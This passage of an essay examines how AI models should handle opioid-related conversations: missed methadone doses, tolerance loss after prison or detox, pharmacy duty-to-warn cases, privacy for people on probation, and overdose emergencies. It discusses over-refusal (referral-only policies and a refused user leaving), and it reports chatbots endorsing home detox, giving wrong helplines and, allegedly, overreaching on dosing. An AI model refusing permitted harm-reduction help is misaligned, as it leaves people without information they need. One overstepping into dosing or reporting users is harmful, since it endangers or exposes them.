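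Rules on missed methadone differ mainly in how many missed days they allow. In England, the government's guidance *Community pharmacy* tells pharmacists to put the prescription on hold after three missed doses in a row and contact the prescriber. NHS Scotland's *Opioid Substitution Treatment* also sets the limit at three days. American federal guidelines call for a new assessment after more than four missed doses, according to R Street Institute's *Safer Solutions*. Scattered missed doses can be a sign of problems with housing, transport or side effects, according to Community Pharmacy Greater Manchester's *Focus on Patient Safety Opiate Substitution Therapy* (2025). The NHS's *How and when to take methadone* tells patients never to take extra to make up for a missed dose.

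When a patient wants to stop buprenorphine, Sonoda, Hilmer and Bello (2025), in *Practical guidance for navigating buprenorphine discontinuation*, suggest that clinicians first ask open questions, such as what made the patient interested in stopping and how any earlier attempt went. If the patient still wants to stop, the plan should include naloxone at home, regular follow-up and an easy way back to the previous treatment. They also cite a study of people who had stopped buprenorphine, which found no association between the length of treatment and later deaths, so someone who has been stable for years can't assume that stopping is safe.

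American experts and officials differ in emphasis on how long treatment should last. Sonoda and colleagues stress that buprenorphine can be lifelong, whereas SAMHSA (2026), in a second April letter, accepts lifelong medication as an option but "not the default for all patients". An assistant doesn't have to settle this, because both want any taper to be gradual and the patient and clinician to decide on it together. WHO (2025) warns that unplanned dose reductions can be life-threatening.

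### Why one fact may work better than a lecture

SAMHSA's toolkit advises clinicians to share facts without lecturing or patronising, and to learn motivational interviewing. The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed this method for people who are in two minds about changing. Someone who is torn about using heroin already knows the arguments on both sides. If a counsellor argues against using, the person tends to argue for it, and may become more convinced by saying it aloud. So the counsellor asks what the person already knows, asks permission to add something, offers one piece of information, and asks what they make of it.

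This approach suits the people in the interviews described earlier, many of whom already knew that tolerance falls. A lecture would only have repeated that fact to the person in Bristol who overdosed soon after a warning, but asking "How do you think that applies to you tonight?" might have revealed the mistake.

Asking permission before raising safety works less well in writing. A counsellor can ask "Can I mention something about safety?" and wait for the answer, but someone using a chatbot may close the window before replying and never see the warning. It is safer for an assistant to give the most important fact straight away, in one sentence, and ask permission before saying more.

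Trials of motivational interviewing for drug and alcohol problems have generally found modest benefits over no treatment, which shrink with time, and little advantage over other kinds of counselling. These trials tested whole sessions led by trained people, so they don't show whether asking permission helps by itself, especially in a chat. The best trial of overdose counselling found no significant reduction in overdoses. The main reasons for being brief are therefore that it could plausibly help and has little downside. SAMHSA's toolkit says that public campaigns based on fear don't work, which is a further reason to avoid alarming people.

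### Should an assistant only refer people to professionals?

There are good arguments for the most cautious policy, which is to send every drug question to a professional. In Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans*, Brenda Curtis of the US National Institutes of Health says that chatbots she helped to test endorsed home detoxification when medical supervision was essential, and gave incorrect helplines. Lana Durjava of the International Network of People Who Use Drugs adds that AI can't feel responsible for the consequences of its advice. A clinician can see that someone is drowsy and prescribe methadone or buprenorphine, which protect people far better than advice.

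An assistant may also lack local knowledge that a support worker may have, such as which clinic will see somebody on a Saturday. For *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026) held workshops in New Jersey with 16 support workers who had personal experience of mental illness or addiction, and with 10 people who used their services. Participants said that generic AI answers often didn't fit local circumstances.

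But a man released on a Friday afternoon may have no appointment until Monday, and in the English records drug-related deaths are most frequent in the first week after release. In many places there is nobody to refer him to, since WHO estimates that fewer than 10% of people who need treatment for opioid dependence receive it. A policy of referral also doesn't prevent the errors that Curtis describes, because an assistant can try to refer someone and still give the wrong helpline.

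Curtis wants clinical testing, and limits that stop AI from independently guiding detoxification or recommending medication, while Durjava wants human oversight and the involvement of people who use drugs. Neither asks for AI to stay silent about drug use. Wang, Jacques and colleagues (2025), in *Positioning AI Tools to Support Online Harm Reduction Practice*, reached a similar position in a workshop with academics, harm reduction workers and an online moderator. Participants saw value in quick, multilingual and less stigmatising answers, provided the system had clear limits.

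Critics of referral-only policies often say that refusals push people towards worse sources. This is plausible, and Sam Nelson closed the tab after ChatGPT refused him in 2023. However, no published study appears to have measured where people go after a refusal or what happens to them.

### Should it answer only what people ask?

Another policy is to answer only the question asked. People may have turned to a chatbot to escape unwanted advice, and an adult who asks about test strips can decide what else they want to know. This policy also avoids volunteering warnings to people they don't apply to.

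A correct answer can leave someone in danger. For example, a man might say he used heroin before a four-month sentence, got out yesterday and wants to know whether test strips detect fentanyl. "Yes" is accurate, but a negative result might persuade him that his old dose is safe.

American courts have considered a similar problem in pharmacies. Heidi Happel was allergic to aspirin and related painkillers, and a Wal-Mart pharmacy had this on file. When she brought in a prescription for one of these drugs, the computer raised an alert. The pharmacist overrode it without warning her or calling her doctor, and she had an allergic reaction. In 2002 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that the pharmacy had a duty to warn, because it already had the information and a phone call would have imposed little burden.

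The man with the test strips has also told the assistant the fact that makes his question dangerous, and writing a sentence takes less effort than making a phone call. In Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy, a Massachusetts case from the same year, CVS had given a customer a short list of a drug's side effects that omitted a serious one. The court held that a pharmacy that takes on informing a customer must do it properly, and the verdict against CVS was $357,000.

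These cases support a duty for assistants only by analogy. Pharmacists hold licences, supply the drug themselves and have a real patient, whereas the person described to an assistant may be a character in a novel. Etkin and Joralemon, writing for the Petrie-Flom Center, note that no court has yet set out what a reasonable AI system must do. The ethical argument is stronger than the legal one. Anyone who knows a fact that could save a person's life, and can mention it in a sentence, needs a good reason not to.

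### When should it raise the risk, and when should it ask?

An assistant should mention lost tolerance without being asked when a person mentions a high-risk transition, such as leaving prison, but only if they have also mentioned using opioids. A man who left prison yesterday and wants help with his CV has given the assistant no reason to bring up heroin, and most people leaving prison don't use it. If he adds that he is trying to stay off heroin this time, the assistant can finish the CV and then add a sentence about tolerance.

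Someone who has gone a few months without opioids may well already know that their tolerance has dropped, so a warning mustn't sound like an accusation. The assistant can say, "After a few months without opioids, an amount you used to handle can stop your breathing," because this describes how bodies work. Saying "You are at high risk of relapse" judges the person, and the assistant has little basis for doing so.

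When the person only hints at a transition, the assistant can ask about it. Asking avoids both a false assumption and a missed danger, but a question can also sound like an accusation, and the answer becomes part of a record. Happel's case doesn't require asking, since the pharmacy's duty there came from information it already had.

An older case, Riff v. Morgan Pharmacy (Pennsylvania, 1986), goes further. A woman took a toxic amount of a migraine medicine because her prescription didn't state the maximum safe dose. The court held that the pharmacist should have checked that she understood or called the doctor, and the jury put 65% of the fault on the pharmacy. By analogy, an assistant should ask for a missing fact when the safe answer depends on it and the conversation is already about someone taking opioids.

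"Have you had a break from opioids lately?" is better than "Have you been in prison?" because it asks about what matters for tolerance. It covers prison, detoxification, missed treatment and a break that someone managed alone, and it lets the person answer without mentioning a criminal record. The person may not reply, so the assistant should give a conditional answer in the same message, such as "If you have, your usual amount could now be too much."

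### Counselling and prescribing

The distinction doctors make between counselling and prescribing suggests how far an assistant should go once it decides to speak. Etkin and Joralemon point out that American doctors can be prosecuted for prescribing drugs such as heroin, but that no federal law forbids them to counsel patients who use these drugs. Guidelines from the American Society of Addiction Medicine recommend "education and counseling on safer drug use". In Conant v. Walters (2002), a federal appeals court protected doctors who recommend marijuana to patients, but distinguished this from prescribing it.

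On this model, an assistant may explain that tolerance falls, what naloxone does and why drinking adds to the danger. It shouldn't tell someone how much heroin to take or write a plan for coming off methadone. SAMHSA's advice to start with the lowest possible amount is close to telling someone how much to take, but an assistant can reasonably repeat it because it includes no figure and no assurance that any amount is safe.

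### Released yesterday

Suppose the man with the question about test strips adds that a friend has invited him over tonight. A good reply might be: "Fentanyl strips work on heroin, but they can't show how strong it is, and they miss some other powerful opioids. If you didn't have any opioids inside, your tolerance has dropped, and an amount you used to handle could stop your breathing. If either of you might use tonight, it's safer to have naloxone in the room and for one of you to stay alert. I can help you find naloxone today. If you were on methadone or buprenorphine in there, I can also look for somewhere to continue it."

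The reply answers his question first. It allows that he may have kept his tolerance in prison and that he may not use at all. The offer to find naloxone depends on where he lives. English pharmacies that provide the service can supply it without a prescription, and Americans can buy it over the counter or get it free from many local programmes, but WHO says access is generally limited to health professionals.

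An overreaching reply might begin, "I'm sorry to hear you're using again." He hasn't said that he is. He may want the strips for his friend, or may be deciding whether to go. The remark is insulting if he has stayed off heroin, and even if he hasn't, he learns from it that people assume the worst when he mentions prison. He may not mention it next time, and then the assistant won't know to warn him.

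### Ten days out of detoxification and craving

A woman writes that she finished a heroin detox ten days ago, that the cravings are awful, and asks whether they ever stop. A good reply might be: "They usually ease, though it can take weeks or months, and a bad day now doesn't mean the detox failed. Medication can help with cravings, and it isn't too late to ask about it. Your tolerance is much lower than it was, so if you ever do use, your old amount could be fatal. Is anyone with you right now? I can help you plan how to get through tonight, or find someone to call about medication."

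Most of this reply is about the cravings, because she asked about them. SAMHSA's toolkit says that methadone and buprenorphine relieve cravings, but a prescriber would have to judge whether either suits someone who has gone ten days without opioids. The question about company is useful because another person could help her through the evening and call an ambulance if needed. If she had written only "detox", the assistant would need to ask what she had stopped taking, because the warning about tolerance is meant for opioids.

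A worse reply would congratulate her on getting clean and tell her not to swap one drug for another by starting buprenorphine. Sonoda and colleagues describe patients who face the same pressure at 12-step meetings, where some members don't count people on medication as sober. This advice could lead her to turn down the best protection available. An assistant shouldn't insist on medication either, but it should make sure she knows that medication is an option.

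Repeating the warning can also do harm. If she answers that she knows about tolerance and wants to talk about tonight, an assistant that still adds a paragraph on overdose to every reply is ignoring her answer. She may leave the conversation without the help she wanted. The assistant should return to the subject only if something changes, such as her saying that a dealer is on his way or that she has started drinking.

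### A week of missed methadone

A man writes that his car broke down and he hasn't been to his methadone clinic for a week. He feels terrible, has a take-home bottle left, and asks whether he can take his usual dose tonight. A good reply might be: "Please don't take it yet. After a week without methadone, your usual dose could be too strong, and the danger can keep rising for hours after you take it. Call your clinic, or an out-of-hours medical line if it's closed. Tell them how many days you've missed and anything else you've taken. They may restart you on a lower dose, which is routine. If you've already taken it, get medical advice now, even if you feel fine. Would you like help explaining to the clinic about the car?"

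This reply is firmer than the other two because he is about to act, and because a week is longer than the English, Scottish and American limits on missed doses. It also prepares him for a delay, since English guidance warns that a pharmacist who can't reach the prescriber may refuse one or more doses. If he expects the delay, he may be less likely to take it as a final rejection and call a dealer. He still needs medical help with withdrawal that night, so the reply mentions an out-of-hours line.

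He may have good reason to dread the call. R Street Institute reports that some American states let clinics discharge patients for missing several doses, and quotes a clinic employee who says this can push people back to the illicit market. Helping him explain the breakdown could make the call easier. His explanation also gives the clinic the kind of information that Community Pharmacy Greater Manchester says treatment services need to step in early.

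The assistant would seriously overreach if it worked out a smaller dose and a schedule for building it back up. A clinician has to set the dose and check on him as he restarts, and if he has a neat schedule, he might think he needn't call. Bowen Wan's parents allege the same kind of overreach. Nobody can give a safe dose for street heroin of unknown strength.

Repeated questions about amounts are also a warning sign. In 1994 the Indiana Supreme Court held, in Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin, that a pharmacist must stop refilling a prescription for a dangerous drug when the customer uses it up unreasonably fast. An assistant that can see the same person asking about larger and larger amounts should raise the pattern rather than treat each request as new.

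### Police, family and people on probation

An assistant shouldn't contact the police, a probation officer or a relative because it thinks someone may use drugs. In the earlier worked example, most flags were false alarms. The person may also be sleeping on the sofa of the relative the assistant contacts, and could lose their only place to stay.

For someone on probation or parole, the consequences can be worse. Drug use often breaks the conditions of release, so reporting it could send them back to custody. They might lose access to their medication in custody and their tolerance might fall, and they would then face the dangers of release again.

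Chat records can have the same effect without anyone making a report. Someone who writes "I used last night and I see my probation officer on Thursday" may be creating evidence against themselves. Many Americans on probation or parole must accept searches of their belongings, sometimes including their phones, and courts can order companies to hand over data. The main American health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to doctors and insurers but generally not to consumer chatbots. The Federal Trade Commission has penalised GoodRx, a prescription discount service, and BetterHelp, an online therapy company, for sharing users' health information with companies such as Facebook.

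An assistant can reduce this risk by asking for less. It can warn someone about tolerance based on roughly how long they have gone without opioids, without asking for the name of the prison, the date of their last use or the friend's address. Conditional wording such as "if you use" also helps, because the person doesn't have to admit to using drugs. Etkin and Joralemon recommend that developers look for risks across all their users instead of tracking individuals.

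If the person asks whether the conversation is private, the assistant should tell them that the company may keep a copy and that a court could obtain it. It can explain how to turn off memory or delete a chat, but it shouldn't promise that deletion removes every copy. Someone already under investigation should ask a lawyer before deleting anything. People who worry about being on record can still get naloxone, because English pharmacies usually supply it anonymously and don't add it to the person's medication record.

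### When someone may be dying

This restraint applies only to people who might be in danger later. When someone describes an emergency happening now, the assistant should drop the background and the permission questions, put the emergency number first, and repeat it until the person confirms that they have called.

| What the person describes | What the assistant should tell them |
|---|---|
| Someone can't be woken, is breathing slowly or gurgling, or has blue or grey lips | Call 911 or 999 now, give naloxone and help them breathe |
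| They took too much methadone and feel very drowsy or find it hard to breathe | Call 911 or 999 now |
| They took too much methadone but feel well | Call 111 in Britain, or a poison control line in the United States, now |
| They have taken something in order to die | Call 911 or 999 now, even if they feel well |
| They are thinking of suicide but have taken nothing | Call or text 988 in the United States, or a local crisis line, and get someone to stay with them |

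SAMHSA's toolkit lists naloxone before the emergency call, while the NHS lists the call first. One person can do both with the phone on speaker. If the caller has no naloxone or doesn't know how to use it, the call handler can tell them what to do. The assistant should also warn against common mistakes such as slapping the person hard, putting them in a cold shower or injecting them with salt water. If the person wakes up and refuses to go to hospital, somebody should stay with them for at least four hours after the last dose of naloxone, in case the overdose returns.

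Fear of the police stops some people from calling. SAMHSA's toolkit says that a caller only has to say "someone is unresponsive and not breathing" and give the location, so they don't have to mention drugs. Most American states have Good Samaritan laws that give people who call for help limited legal protection, which doesn't always cover probation violations. An assistant should say that the person could die within minutes and that the call has to come first, but it shouldn't promise that nobody will get into trouble.

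An assistant that can place calls should do so only if the user describes an emergency in progress and can't make the call. It should tell them what it is doing and ask where they are. For lesser risks, it can refer the user to human help without contacting anyone. Drugbot does this when it detects signs of overdose risk, wounds or first-time injecting.

Suicidal intent is harder to recognise than an overdose, and someone who writes "I don't care if I wake up" may not have decided to die. The assistant should ask directly, "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" If the answer is yes, it should ask whether they have already taken anything and whether the drugs are within reach. In the United States, 988 is the right number for someone in crisis who has taken nothing, although its counsellors sometimes have to send an ambulance or the police. A person on probation may want to know that before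 they call. If they ask, the assistant should answer truthfully, then keep the conversation on who can be with them tonight.
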